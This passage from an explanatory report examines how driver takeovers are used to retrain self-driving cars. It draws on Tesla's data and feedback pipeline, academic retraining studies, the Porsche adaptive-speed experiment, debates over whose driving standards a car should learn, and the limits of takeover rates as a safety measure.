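Copying the takeovers without repairing them still gained 26 scenes overall compared with no retraining, while repairing them gained 63. Copying lost five scenes when another vehicle cut in and one when the car had to pass an obstacle. Late corrections would be expected to cause such losses, but these are small enough that they could be chance.

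In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. With the original policy, the car braked at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. With the retrained policy, it started braking earlier, reached up to 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a stop.

Moving corrections earlier seems to have helped a great deal. The policy passed 75.3 percent of scenes with only the half-second shift, 75.9 percent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5 percent with all five shifts. Many drivers may have been about two seconds late, or the scorer may have benefited from having more choice. The variants of the car's own plans were just as important, since the policy passed only 73.2 percent without them. However, making five variants of each plan instead of three lowered the result to 78.6 percent, so the method is sensitive to settings that engineers have to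 find by trial. Ren and colleagues don't report how much the results vary when they repeat the same training.

Other ways of using the same data did less well. Improving the recorded paths with hand-written penalties and constraints brought the pass rate to only 71.9 percent, although this was the best method on narrow roads with oncoming traffic. Training the policy directly to produce paths with high scores reached 77.3 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that the policy trained this way drifted towards kinds of paths that the scorer had not been trained to rate.

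An important weakness of the test is that the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does. If the retrained car brakes earlier than the real one did, a vehicle behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. In other scenes the car may pass when it shouldn't, because an oncoming driver in the recording made room for the human who had taken over. The test also doesn't check whether the car makes reasonable progress. Since every scene comes from a takeover, the results don't show whether retraining made ordinary driving worse. Ren and colleagues report no road test of the retrained policy.

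Their method also does little about corrections that were themselves wrong. It replaces only the targets from before the takeover. After that, the driver's path remains the target, and the scorer learns from it at full weight as an example of good driving. If the driver swerved around the delivery van into oncoming traffic, the policy still learns to copy the swerve.

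## What do companies do with takeovers on public roads?

Companies use takeovers to find faults, collect training examples, and check whether a new software version would handle the same situation better. Tesla has publicly described most of these steps, but it has not explained how a customer's takeover changes the policy that drives its cars today.

Suppose a Tesla in supervised driving is passing a row of parked cars when a pedestrian steps out from between them. The car doesn't move over far enough, so the driver takes the wheel and steers further away.

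### From the car to Tesla's servers

The car first has to save the event, because Tesla cannot keep everything its cars record. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said the company has to reduce 500 years of driving to the parts worth training on. Engineers can write a fixed trigger for saving a clip, or run a small neural network that detects one kind of scene. They can also compare what the policy predicted with what happened. This comparison would probably flag the pedestrian event, because the policy had not planned the driver's swerve. Elluswamy did not mention takeovers as a trigger, but former employees have described watching clips of them, so at least some reach the company.

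Tesla also makes the comparison in shadow mode, while a person drives. At Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019, Elon Musk indicated that the network learns both when Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, is on and when it is off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). More precisely, the cars only collect examples, and Tesla trains the network later on its own computers.

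Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022) include an example that Tesla presented. A car had stopped at the entrance to a junction, and Autopilot planned to slow down and give way to it. The driver saw that the car was empty and drove past. Autopilot would have been right to give way if someone had been about to drive off, so labelling its plan "avoid" would have taught the wrong lesson. Tesla instead used the clip to improve its detection of parked cars. Engineers also assembled 126 videos to test for the opposite mistake, in which the system took a waiting car for a parked one, and used another 13,900 to correct it.

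Engineers can repeat this cycle as often as they like. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's report on a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, one training dataset went through the shadow-mode loop seven times and ended up with a million ten-second videos.

### "Why did you intervene?"

The video shows engineers what the driver did, but usually not why. Since 2023, Tesla has let drivers explain takeovers in optional voice notes. A question also appeared on the screen after each takeover and disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

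In late April 2026, with version 14.3.2 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla made the question of why a driver intervened stay on the screen until the driver answers. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) describes three designs that Tesla released in quick succession. The first offered "preference", "comfort", "critical" and "other". The second replaced "other" with "navigation", because drivers had no good way to report a wrong route. The third shrank the window so that it no longer blocked the map and climate controls. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* reports that the window now showed the question "Why did you intervene?" with the answers "navigation", "preference", "discomfort" and "critical". A driver could leave the question open and answer it later.

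Many takeovers only concern navigation, and such answers could help engineers leave these out when training the car to avoid rejected actions. But several drivers told Electrek that they tap any answer to clear the screen, because the choices often don't fit. Ro (2026), in *Tesla implements an undismissible feedback window when intervening FSD*, reports the same habit. Other drivers pressed the microphone button twice, which sent Tesla an empty voice note. Even drivers who want to help may have no correct answer to choose. According to TeslaMagz, owners who take over to back into a charging space often choose "preference", and Tesla receives what looks like a complaint.

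Random answers make the rarest category the least reliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, and a fifth of drivers tap one of the four answers at random while the rest answer correctly. The drivers who answer correctly mark 16 takeovers as critical. The random tappers mark about 50, of which only one is likely to be right. An engineer who opens all 66 recordings will find about 17 critical takeovers. Answers in the common categories are much more reliable. If 400 of the takeovers concerned navigation, about 340 of the 370 "navigation" answers would be correct.

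Tesla changed the answers again in June 2026, with version 14.3.4. According to Yeslak, which sells Tesla accessories, the company added "parking", brought back "other", and removed "preference" and "discomfort". Yeslak says Tesla made these changes because it only wants answers it can act on. "Discomfort" was the only answer drivers could use to report that the car had done something unpleasant but not dangerous, though "parking" is more useful to engineers than "preference". A driver who steers away from a pedestrian because the car was a little too close now has no obvious way to report that. Michell (2026), in *Tesla cambia su sistema FSD*, reported later that month that Tesla had also removed shortcuts for bypassing the question.

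Drivers' answers seem to have influenced what engineers worked on. Basenor's *FSD Intervention Data* (2026), from another accessory seller, reports that parking had become by far the most common reason for taking over. Musk promised that the car would soon remember where its owner likes to park, and said that safety-critical takeovers had mostly stopped. Tesla's release notes for version 14.3.4, which Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) reproduces, include more decisive parking. That fits the drivers' answers, but people had complained about parking before the menu included it.

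### The labelling office

Tesla's employees then watch some of the clips. The company used to outsource this work, but found that slow and was unhappy with the quality. By August 2021 it had more than 1,000 labellers of its own, who worked closely with its engineers, according to its presentation *Tesla AI Day 2021*.

Much of what Tesla calls labelling is marking objects in a scene, such as kerbs, traffic lights and other vehicles, and software does a large part of it. The software works on clips of 45 seconds to a minute, recorded by customers' cars as well as Tesla's own. Because each recording is already finished, the software can use later footage to work out what was there earlier. In the example with the parked cars, it could trace the pedestrian back to before the car's cameras could see them. In one project, Tesla had its cars send clips in which something blocked the view, such as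 snow falling off a lorry. The software labelled 10,000 of them within a week, which would have taken people several months.

People still have to judge how the car drove. A May 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management, describes this work at Tesla, based on interviews with nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Hundreds of people in a Utah office watched clips of supervised driving, annotated good and bad driving, and passed problems on to engineers. A separate group in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Two former employees had seen clips in which the system failed to recognise people on a crossing and the driver took over at the last second.

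Priorities changed often. Four of the former employees said managers frequently started projects because of a news report or social media post. One such project followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. Another dealt with railway crossings, after reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. In the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, the Utah staff doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. So a fault on a street in Austin, or one that had embarrassed the company online, could get attention before a more common fault elsewhere.

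Five of the labellers said that clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and managers treated it as a low priority. One reported cars exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Takeovers are a poor way to discover speeding, because a driver who chose that mode, or who normally drives at that speed, has no reason to intervene. Tesla also doesn't regard all speeding as a mistake. In *Article 39*, its evidence for approval in Europe, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

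Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The reporters did not see the videos, and each labeller saw only the clips managers assigned. Tesla picks many clips because something went wrong, so the interviews are good evidence of which faults occurred and how the office handled them, but not of how often the faults occur on the road.

### Training, replay and release

The least documented step is how a reviewed takeover changes the car's driving. This was clearer a few years ago, when Tesla's cars still compared separate manoeuvres before choosing one. In 2021 Tesla's engineers listed takeovers, along with collisions, discomfort and travel time, among the factors that could count against a manoeuvre. In 2022 they described a small network that estimated how likely each manoeuvre was to cause a takeover in the next few seconds. It was trained on takeovers by owners who were testing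 the system. A second network scored how closely each manoeuvre resembled human driving.

Suppose the first network predicted a 30 percent chance of a takeover if the car drove on ahead of a pedestrian and a 2 percent chance if it waited. That would count in favour of waiting, whether earlier drivers had taken over because of real danger or because they were nervous.

Tesla has since moved to a single network that turns camera images directly into driving. *Article 39* describes it as imitating good human driving. The release notes for version 14.3.4 mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage, but the entry doesn't specify what earns or loses reward. A penalty for takeovers would be a natural next step after the 2022 network, but Tesla hasn't confirmed that it uses one.

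Engineers then check a new version against old failures. In 2021 Tesla showed how it rebuilt a failure as a simulated scene and had the software drive through it again. The company was running more than a million tests a week on over 3,000 of the computers it installs in its cars. By 2025 its engineers could also use a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras as the simulated car moves. Elluswamy showed an old clip in which the car had passed close to a pedestrian. When a newer policy drove the simulated scene, the car began to move over as soon as the pedestrian appeared from behind a parked car. Engineers can also alter a scene, for example by making a vehicle in the next lane cut across.

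The pedestrian's simulated response to the new path is still a guess, and a collection of old failures provides little information about new ones. The former labellers told Reuters that each update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse. Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles between takeovers, and one employee said the figure went up and down "like the stock market". Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of developing such a system. A random sample of recordings would be mostly dull highway driving, so engineers have to build a balanced set of test scenes, which he called very tedious work.

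Tesla's own drivers also test the new version on public roads and closed tracks before customers receive it. Customers' takeovers then start the process again.

| Step | What Tesla or its former employees have described | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed rules, small networks, and comparing predictions with events | Whether every takeover saves a clip |
| Upload | Clips from customers' cars and Tesla's own | What share of takeovers Tesla receives as video |
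| Sorting | The question on the screen and voice notes | How engineers combine the answers with the video |
| Human review | Labellers annotate driving and report problems to engineers | How many takeovers a person ever looks at |
| Training | Takeovers as a cost for manoeuvres, in 2021 and 2022 | How takeovers train the current policy |
| Replay | New versions drive through old failures | What result a version needs before release |
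| Release | Tests by Tesla's drivers, then updates to customers | How much a single takeover contributes to an update |

### What other companies have described

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo works out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The company simulates the seconds after a takeover with its own software still driving. The data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. The cars had 18 real contacts with other vehicles, people or objects, most of them minor. The simulations added another 29 that would have happened without a takeover.

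This replay distinguishes a takeover that prevented a collision from one that only reassured the operator. Yang and colleagues later filtered takeovers on self-driving buses in a similar way. However, Waymo's replay checks only for contact, so it records none if the car would have missed the pedestrian by 20 centimetres, even though the operator may have been right to take over. Schwall and colleagues used the results to measure safety. Engineers could also use them to choose training examples, but the paper is not evidence that Waymo does so.

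Wayve has been open about using takeovers for training since its 2018 experiment on a private road. In a 2019 post, *Learning to drive like a human*, the company described a driving policy for public roads in Cambridge that learned from expert drivers' demonstrations and safety drivers' interventions.

comma.ai, the American company behind the open-source system openpilot, relies less on the moment of takeover. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), its researchers train the policy in simulators built from recorded driving. The policy can drift off course there and practise getting back, without a driver having to correct it on the road.

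Ren and colleagues' study of Chinese production cars gives the best public account of the training step. It covers the process from saved recordings to tests in rebuilt scenes, but not release. Together these accounts cover every step, but no company has published all the steps for the same system.

### Test drivers and customers as teachers

Waymo's takeovers came from trained operators, whereas most of Tesla's come from customers on ordinary trips. A company can tell its test drivers when to take over and ask them afterwards what they saw. With customers, it usually has to guess the reason from how they used the controls or from one tap on a screen.

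Customers make up for this by driving many more miles. By the time of *Article 39*, owners had driven more than 6.5 billion miles with Tesla's system active, while the company's engineering fleet had driven about 793,000 miles in eight European countries. A test driver might drive for years without seeing a couple and their dog running along a highway. Tesla's engineers simulated that scene because even customers' cars rarely record anything like it.

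Customers decide where to use the system. Traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. The places where the car most needs correcting may therefore produce few takeovers. Shadow mode can partly fill this gap because it collects data while the owner is driving. A company can also send a test driver to a difficult junction repeatedly.

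Electrek objects that Tesla turns subscribers who pay up to $99 a month into unpaid testers, and that it asks them to explain a takeover just when they should be watching the road. An employed test driver can deal with a pedestrian first and explain the takeover later, or leave the notes to a colleague in the passenger seat.

Tesla also used monitors to supervise its robotaxis in Austin. Some sat in the front passenger seat, and others watched remotely, ready to take control. Labellers in Utah could see in the videos when a remote monitor had taken over. Paying attention is a monitor's job, but a remote one sees the street only through cameras and doesn't feel the car brake or swerve.

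### Consent and privacy

A recording of a takeover can include the driver's voice, the street where they live and people who did not agree to be recorded. Tesla's early voice notes lasted up to ten seconds and uploaded automatically unless the driver cancelled them, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11*. Tesla North describes the current voice messages as anonymous.

Anonymity is harder to guarantee for video. Tesla promised in its privacy notice that camera recordings would not be linked to the owner or the car. But in April 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared private and embarrassing clips from customers' cars with each other between 2019 and 2022. Seven former employees said their software could show where a clip had been recorded, which might reveal where the owner lived. In the 2026 interviews, former labellers described tighter control. They said they could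 open only the clips assigned to them and needed special permission to see near misses, although some of that footage still reached other teams.

comma.ai publishes its terms alongside openpilot's code. The system uploads driving data by default, including video from the road-facing cameras and the car's location, and users can switch this off. It records the driver-facing camera and the microphone only if the user agrees separately. Anyone who accepts the terms gives the company a permanent and irrevocable right to use the data, so a driver who later changes their mind can stop new uploads but cannot withdraw that right for the old ones.

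## Whose idea of acceptable driving does the car learn?

A car trained on takeovers learns the standards of whoever was driving, unless engineers choose another standard. Drivers take over to prevent a crash, to obey the law, out of courtesy to other people on the road, or because they like to drive differently. Pedestrians and cyclists also have standards for how cars should behave around them, but they can't take over the car.

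Suppose a supervised self-driving car slows to 50 km/h as it enters a village because it has detected that limit. The driver presses the accelerator and holds 60 for the next 80 metres. If the car's computer treats the driver's correction as right, it will label the car's plan "avoid", but that label could mean any of four things.

| Standard | Why the driver pressed the accelerator | What was wrong with the plan | What the car should learn |
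|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A lorry close behind wasn't slowing down | It risked a crash | Slow down earlier and more gently when someone is close behind |
| Law | The sign applied to a side road, and the real limit was 70 | It followed the wrong limit | Match signs to roads correctly |
| Courtesy | Someone was waiting to pull out behind the car | It held another person up | Clear the gap when someone is waiting |
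| Personal taste | The driver finds 50 tedious | This driver disliked it | At most, go faster for this driver |

Under some standards, the driver's action deserves the "avoid" label instead. If the limit really was 50, the car was driving legally until the driver sped up. Pressing the accelerator can also be dangerous. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, American crash investigators found that a driver who hit a house in Texas and killed a woman had overridden Autopilot by pressing the pedal all the way down.

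A car can also meet one standard while failing another. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's system over about 400 kilometres. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car was courteous to pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them. But it averaged 44 km/h on the 30 km/h roads tested around Brussels, and it tried to overtake cyclists on streets where that is illegal. The cause of the speeding isn't clear. The screen often showed a limit of 50 even after the system had recognised a 30 sign, so the car may have been following the wrong limit rather than copying drivers who speed.

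### A car that learns its driver's favourite speeds

Researchers at Porsche built a system that treats every pedal press as a sign of the driver's preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* starts from a production system that controls only the car's speed. The production system uses a map to plan a speed for every point on the road, always within the speed limit. Drivers can override it with the pedals or change its set speed, but it doesn't save these changes, so they have to repeat them on the next trip.

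The new version remembers them for each place separately. Earlier research at Porsche had found that drivers intervened consistently in a few particular bends but not in other, similar ones, so a general preference for faster cornering would have been the wrong lesson. After each drive, the computer processes the pedal presses as follows:

1. It stretches each correction backwards, because people react late. If the correction ended at distance *d*ₙ, a point at distance *d* moves to *d* − 0.5 × (*d*ₙ − *d*). In the village, the driver's 80-metre correction would now begin 40 metres before the sign and end where it did before.
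2. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join up with the driving before it.
3. It averages the result with the speeds the system had planned, because people tend to overcorrect. Where the car planned 50 and the driver did 60, the new speed is 55.
4. It smooths the new speeds and uses them as the plan for the next drive.

The researchers limited the backward stretch to three seconds of driving and shortened it near sharp bends. The computer copies changes to the set speed without averaging them.

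Averaging slows the learning but doesn't cap the speed the car can learn. If the driver accelerates to 60 on every trip, the planned speed in the village rises from 50 to 55, then to 57.5 and 58.75. The adaptive system can therefore learn to break the speed limit, which the original system always obeyed.

The researchers tested both versions with 43 people who regularly used driver assistance. Each participant drove a winding 4.5-kilometre country road in a simulator on a moving platform. Each drive took about three and a half minutes. Participants made two drives with the original system, intervening whenever they liked, and a third without intervening. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had learned from their second drive and updated itself after each further drive with interventions.

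| Measure | Original system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under any intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| Time with a pedal pressed | 22.32% | 12.04% |
| Time with a changed set speed | 39.76% | 12.42% |

Of the 43 participants, 34 gave the adaptive system a higher general rating and six a lower one. Forty preferred its speeds.

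These differences are large, but the study's design probably exaggerates them. Everyone tried the original system first, because the adaptive one needed their corrections to learn from. By the time they tried the adaptive system, they knew the road and the simulator better. The researchers had also told them that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, so they may have been disappointed when the original repeated the same speeds.

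The drop in interventions depends partly on how the researchers counted them. With the original system, a changed set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it was active, but with the adaptive system, only new changes counted. If a driver wanted to go 5 km/h over the limit along the whole route, the original system would score 100 percent and a fully adapted one would score zero, even though the car would go equally fast with both. The figure therefore measures how much effort the driver saved.

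The adaptive system also learned from accidental inputs, which the affected drivers found difficult and irritating to undo. The researchers suggest that a future version should learn only where a driver intervenes repeatedly, and should sort interventions by cause, because many takeovers have nothing to do with the driver's preferences. The most common complaint was that the car didn't explain its behavior. It could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 while driving faster or slower. Several people gave this as their main reason for rating the original system higher overall, even though they preferred the adaptive system's speeds.

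### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Porsche's researchers could have recorded how each person drives by hand and copied that, as many developers of personalised systems do. Some developers still assume that people want this. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the expectation that an automated car's style should closely resemble its user's own.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption on 15 students in a simulator. Each student drove a route by hand. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as a passenger while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers didn't tell the students that one style was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it.

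Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. But in each task, 80 to 93 percent of them chose the style they *thought* was closest to theirs, and 46 to 67 percent failed to identify their own driving. One student, without recognizing their own drive, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The students' preference for defensive driving was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and in another they chose a style more aggressive than their own. The simulator also didn't move, which makes speed harder to judge.

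Later research found a smaller gap. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people short written descriptions of a road, the weather and the traffic. They asked how fast each person would drive there and how fast an automated car should go. On highways and secondary roads, people wanted the car to go about three km/h slower than they would. The gap depended on how much they trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

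difference in km/h = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust.

People with the lowest trust would want the car to drive 7.8 km/h slower than they do, while those with the highest trust would want almost the same speed. But trust explained only about 15 percent of the variation, and people may answer differently in a moving car. Delmas and colleagues also cite several studies in which people preferred a car that drove like them, and one in which older people, whose own driving had slowed with age, preferred a faster style.

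Drivers may care more about convenience than about whether a car drives the way they do. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes for them, even though its path was quite different from their own.

The evidence doesn't settle how much people want the car's driving to differ from their own, but it gives engineers good reason not to assume that an owner's demonstrations show how the owner wants the car to drive. Corrections are better evidence of what the owner wants, because people make them while being driven by the car. Neither demonstrations nor corrections show whether the owner's wishes are acceptable to anyone else.

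### Rolling through stop signs

American drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when nobody is coming, although the law requires a complete stop. In October 2020 Tesla released a feature that made its cars roll through too. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), submitted to the regulator NHTSA, lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings, and every road into the junction had to have a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 miles per hour, have a clear enough view, and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

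The rolling stops were almost certainly programmed. A policy learned from human drivers would not have had a switch in the settings and an exact speed at which the behaviour ended. Trained networks probably helped detect the pedestrians and other cars, but Tesla's engineers decided that the car could roll through the stop.

NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars with a software update that switched the feature off. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, but it accepted in its report that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

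Engineers can't easily switch off a habit the car has learned from human drivers. In 2023 Tesla demonstrated version 12 of its system, which had learned to drive from human examples. InsideEVs reports that the car slowed at one stop sign but didn't fully stop. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said during the drive that only 0.5 percent of people stop fully. At that rate, a policy that copies the most common action would never learn to do so.

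Takeovers wouldn't correct rolling stops, just as they rarely reveal speeding. A driver used to rolling stops may even press the accelerator if the car's stop feels too long. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

By then NHTSA had objected to several other behaviours. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars and concedes that the system could, in rare circumstances, infringe "local traffic laws or customs". For example, it could drive through a yellow light that was about to turn red, pause too briefly at a stop sign, go straight on from a turn-only lane, or speed because the driver had told the car to exceed the limit. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars anyway. The report doesn't specify which of these behaviours the system had learned. In 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information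 about complaints that included going straight on from turn-only lanes, so the recall update had evidently not ended them.

### Choosing whose driving counts

One option is to learn only from good drivers. According to a biography of Musk quoted in Greenspun (2023), Tesla employees graded videos from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". At best, this gives the car better habits than most people have. But the company's graders decide what good driving is, and they may share the habits of everyone else. A grader who insisted on complete stops would have to throw out about 199 of every 200 recordings at stop signs. The Uber standard also leaves out cyclists and other road users, because only passengers rate the driver.

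Engineers could instead average the behaviour of many drivers. One nervous person or one accidental press then has little effect, and the car behaves much as others expect it to. Tesla has similarly defended its cars' speed by saying that they match the surrounding traffic. The main drawback is that a common offence becomes the car's normal behaviour. If 70 of 100 drivers go through the village at 60 and the rest at 50, the average is 57, which is illegal. Averaging can also combine two sensible actions into a bad one. If some drivers stop at a yellow light and others drive through, the car could stop in the middle of the junction.

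Personalising the car is the approach with the best evidence of pleasing its driver. Newer systems can also follow direct requests. In tests of *Drive My Way* (2026), a personalised driving model, an instruction to drive aggressively produced higher speeds and shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead, while a conservative one produced larger margins. Following such requests is harmless when the choice affects only the people in the car, such as how briskly it pulls away on an empty road, but a shorter gap also affects the driver ahead, who didn't agree to it.

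In the village, a small difference in preferred speed can determine whether the car hits someone. Suppose a child runs into the road 26 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, it stops just in time. From 60 km/h, the driver's preferred speed, it hits the child at about 41 km/h. From 55 km/h, the speed that averaging produces after one drive, it hits the child at just under 30 km/h.

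Companies can limit drivers' choices, but they have to decide where to set the limits. After the 2023 recall, Tesla stopped letting drivers set a fixed number of miles per hour above the speed limit but kept a percentage setting. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the car also began to show a glow behind the speed-limit symbol when the set speed was more than 50 percent over the detected limit, which means above 45 miles per hour in a 30-mile-per-hour zone.

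The remaining option is to have fixed legal rules override whatever the car has learned. An engineer could keep Porsche's learning method but never let the planned speed exceed the limit. The car would still learn to drive through a village at 45 for someone who prefers that speed, if it is below the limit, but someone who prefers 60, above the limit, would have to hold the accelerator down on every trip. Such a rule needs no examples of good driving, regulators can test it, and it protects people outside the car even if no driver cares about it.

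The main drawback of a strict rule is that it applies even where breaking the law would be sensible, for example to get around a broken-down lorry. If engineers write exceptions, they again face an endless list of rare cases. Rules also work only if the car can identify which one applies. A strict speed cap would not have helped in Brussels wherever the car registered the limit as 50 km/h.

Officials in countries that have approved Tesla's system say the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws, so a company can present speeding as the driver's choice. It can't do that with a driverless taxi. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that American regulators are examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit near schools.

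There is a strong case for fixed rules on speed limits and stop signs, because drivers break these laws so routinely that a car can't learn them from demonstrations or takeovers. The car can then choose among the allowed actions according to personal taste. Courtesy is harder to handle, because the law barely covers how much room to leave or when to let someone go first, and the person in the car isn't the one who suffers if the car gets it wrong.

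### Asking the people outside the car

*Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes a proposal to include a term for courtesy to other drivers in the formula that the car optimises. The proposal's developers argue that as cars get better at pursuing only their own safety, speed and driving quality, they go from being too cautious to being too aggressive. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give courtesy relative to arriving sooner.

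Fox and Ludvig (2024), in *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, let pedestrians influence how a simulated car drove. Their 124 participants moved a figure across a road in a simple computer game and judged how the car behaved towards them. The car had learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward made up of three parts, each between 0 and 1, for speed, closeness to its destination and steady steering. The researchers raised one of these parts to a power, which they chose using the judgements. For example, raising a reward of 0.5 to the power of 2 reduces it to 0.25. They then retrained the car with the changed reward, and the participants judged the new version.

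The participants' ratings of the car improved strongly at first, and the results suggested that making its movements more predictable would help most. The participants needed no driving skill, and they could object to behaviour that might not have bothered anyone in the car. But they were judging a car on a screen, so they were in no danger if it came too close.

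## Do fewer takeovers mean a safer car?

A falling takeover rate means a safer car only if the roads, the supervisors and their standards stay the same. Cars need fewer takeovers after training on human corrections, but the published road tests are small. The rate also falls when people use the system on easier roads, trust it more or watch it less closely.

### Evidence from real roads

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a real vehicle that learned to drive under human supervision. For the first 10,000 steps, the untrained policy drove more or less at random, and the supervisor took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about 40,000 steps. At around 50,000, the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and the takeover rate jumped. By 60,000 steps it was falling again, and by 80,000 the car completed the route without help.

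The policy started with no driving skill, so its improvement came from this training. But it learned one set of conditions at a time, and the jump at 50,000 steps happened because the researchers had given it a harder test, not because it had become a worse driver.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports field tests over nine rounds of driving and retraining. When an obstacle cut in from the side, the expert who took over usually stopped abruptly. Over the nine rounds, the policy learned to pass behind the obstacle instead, so it stopped less often. The expert prevented collisions while the policy was learning, but the policy learned this better manoeuvre through its own practice, since copying the expert would have taught it to stop.

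*World Engine* (2026) reports the road test closest to ordinary driving. It retrained the policy of Huawei's driving system, which more than a million vehicles use. The original policy had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 cities. The researchers ran a policy through recorded traffic, picked out the scenes in which its path hit something or left the road, and rebuilt them in a simulator. They then used software to vary the behaviour of the other vehicles, and trained the policy on these scenes with reinforcement learning.

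In Huawei's own closed-loop simulations, the retrained policy had fewer failures of every kind.

| Simulated scenes | Number of scenes | Type of collision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | With pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | At intersections | −24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | With the vehicle cutting in | −45.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | With moving objects | −13.2% |
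| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | With stationary objects | −20.0% |

The researchers then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, with two daytime runs on a 65-kilometre route and one night run on a 70-kilometre route. The retrained policy needed no takeovers. The original needed one, when a driver in the next lane began to merge without noticing the test car. The original policy tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change.

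One takeover against none is very weak evidence of improvement. If both policies needed one takeover every 200 kilometres on average, each would have a 37 percent chance of finishing the test without any. The simulations are much better evidence, although, as usual in simulations, other road users' reactions are guesses.

These gains did not come directly from human corrections. The training used recorded human driving, but a computer found the failures and a formula rewarded the better responses. Ren and colleagues make the same point about this and similar methods. Their own method learns from drivers' corrections and improved the driving in rebuilt scenes, but they report no road test. So no large road test of a production car has yet shown how much drivers' corrections improved its driving.

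Further training isn't certain to help either. When the *World Engine* researchers retrained a smaller policy several times in a row, its driving became unstable. They suspect the policy was too small to learn new behavior without forgetting old behavior. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* also warns that more data doesn't always produce better driving, and proposes a method meant to ensure that further training never makes the car worse. Without such a guarantee, a company has to test every new version, and the takeover rate is the obvious measure.

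### How the rate can fall while the car stays the same

Suppose a car needs one takeover every 200 miles on highways and one every 10 miles in cities. An owner who uses the system for 500 highway miles and 500 city miles will take over about 52 times, or once every 19 miles. If the owner switches to 900 highway miles and 100 city miles, that drops to about 14 takeovers, or one every 69 miles. The takeover rate has improved by a factor of more than three even though the driving policy hasn't changed.

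To compare takeover rates between versions of a car, engineers need to test them on the same roads and with the same supervisors. One supervisor may take over when the car passes a cyclist with less than a metre to spare, while another waits until the gap is half a metre. A company could lower its takeover rate without changing the car by telling supervisors to wait longer before taking over.

Even the same driver's threshold for taking over changes with experience. Someone who has watched the car handle a junction 50 times will let it edge forward when they would have braked in the first week. Their takeover rate falls whether they are sensibly avoiding needless takeovers or have stopped checking for cyclists.

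### California's disengagement reports

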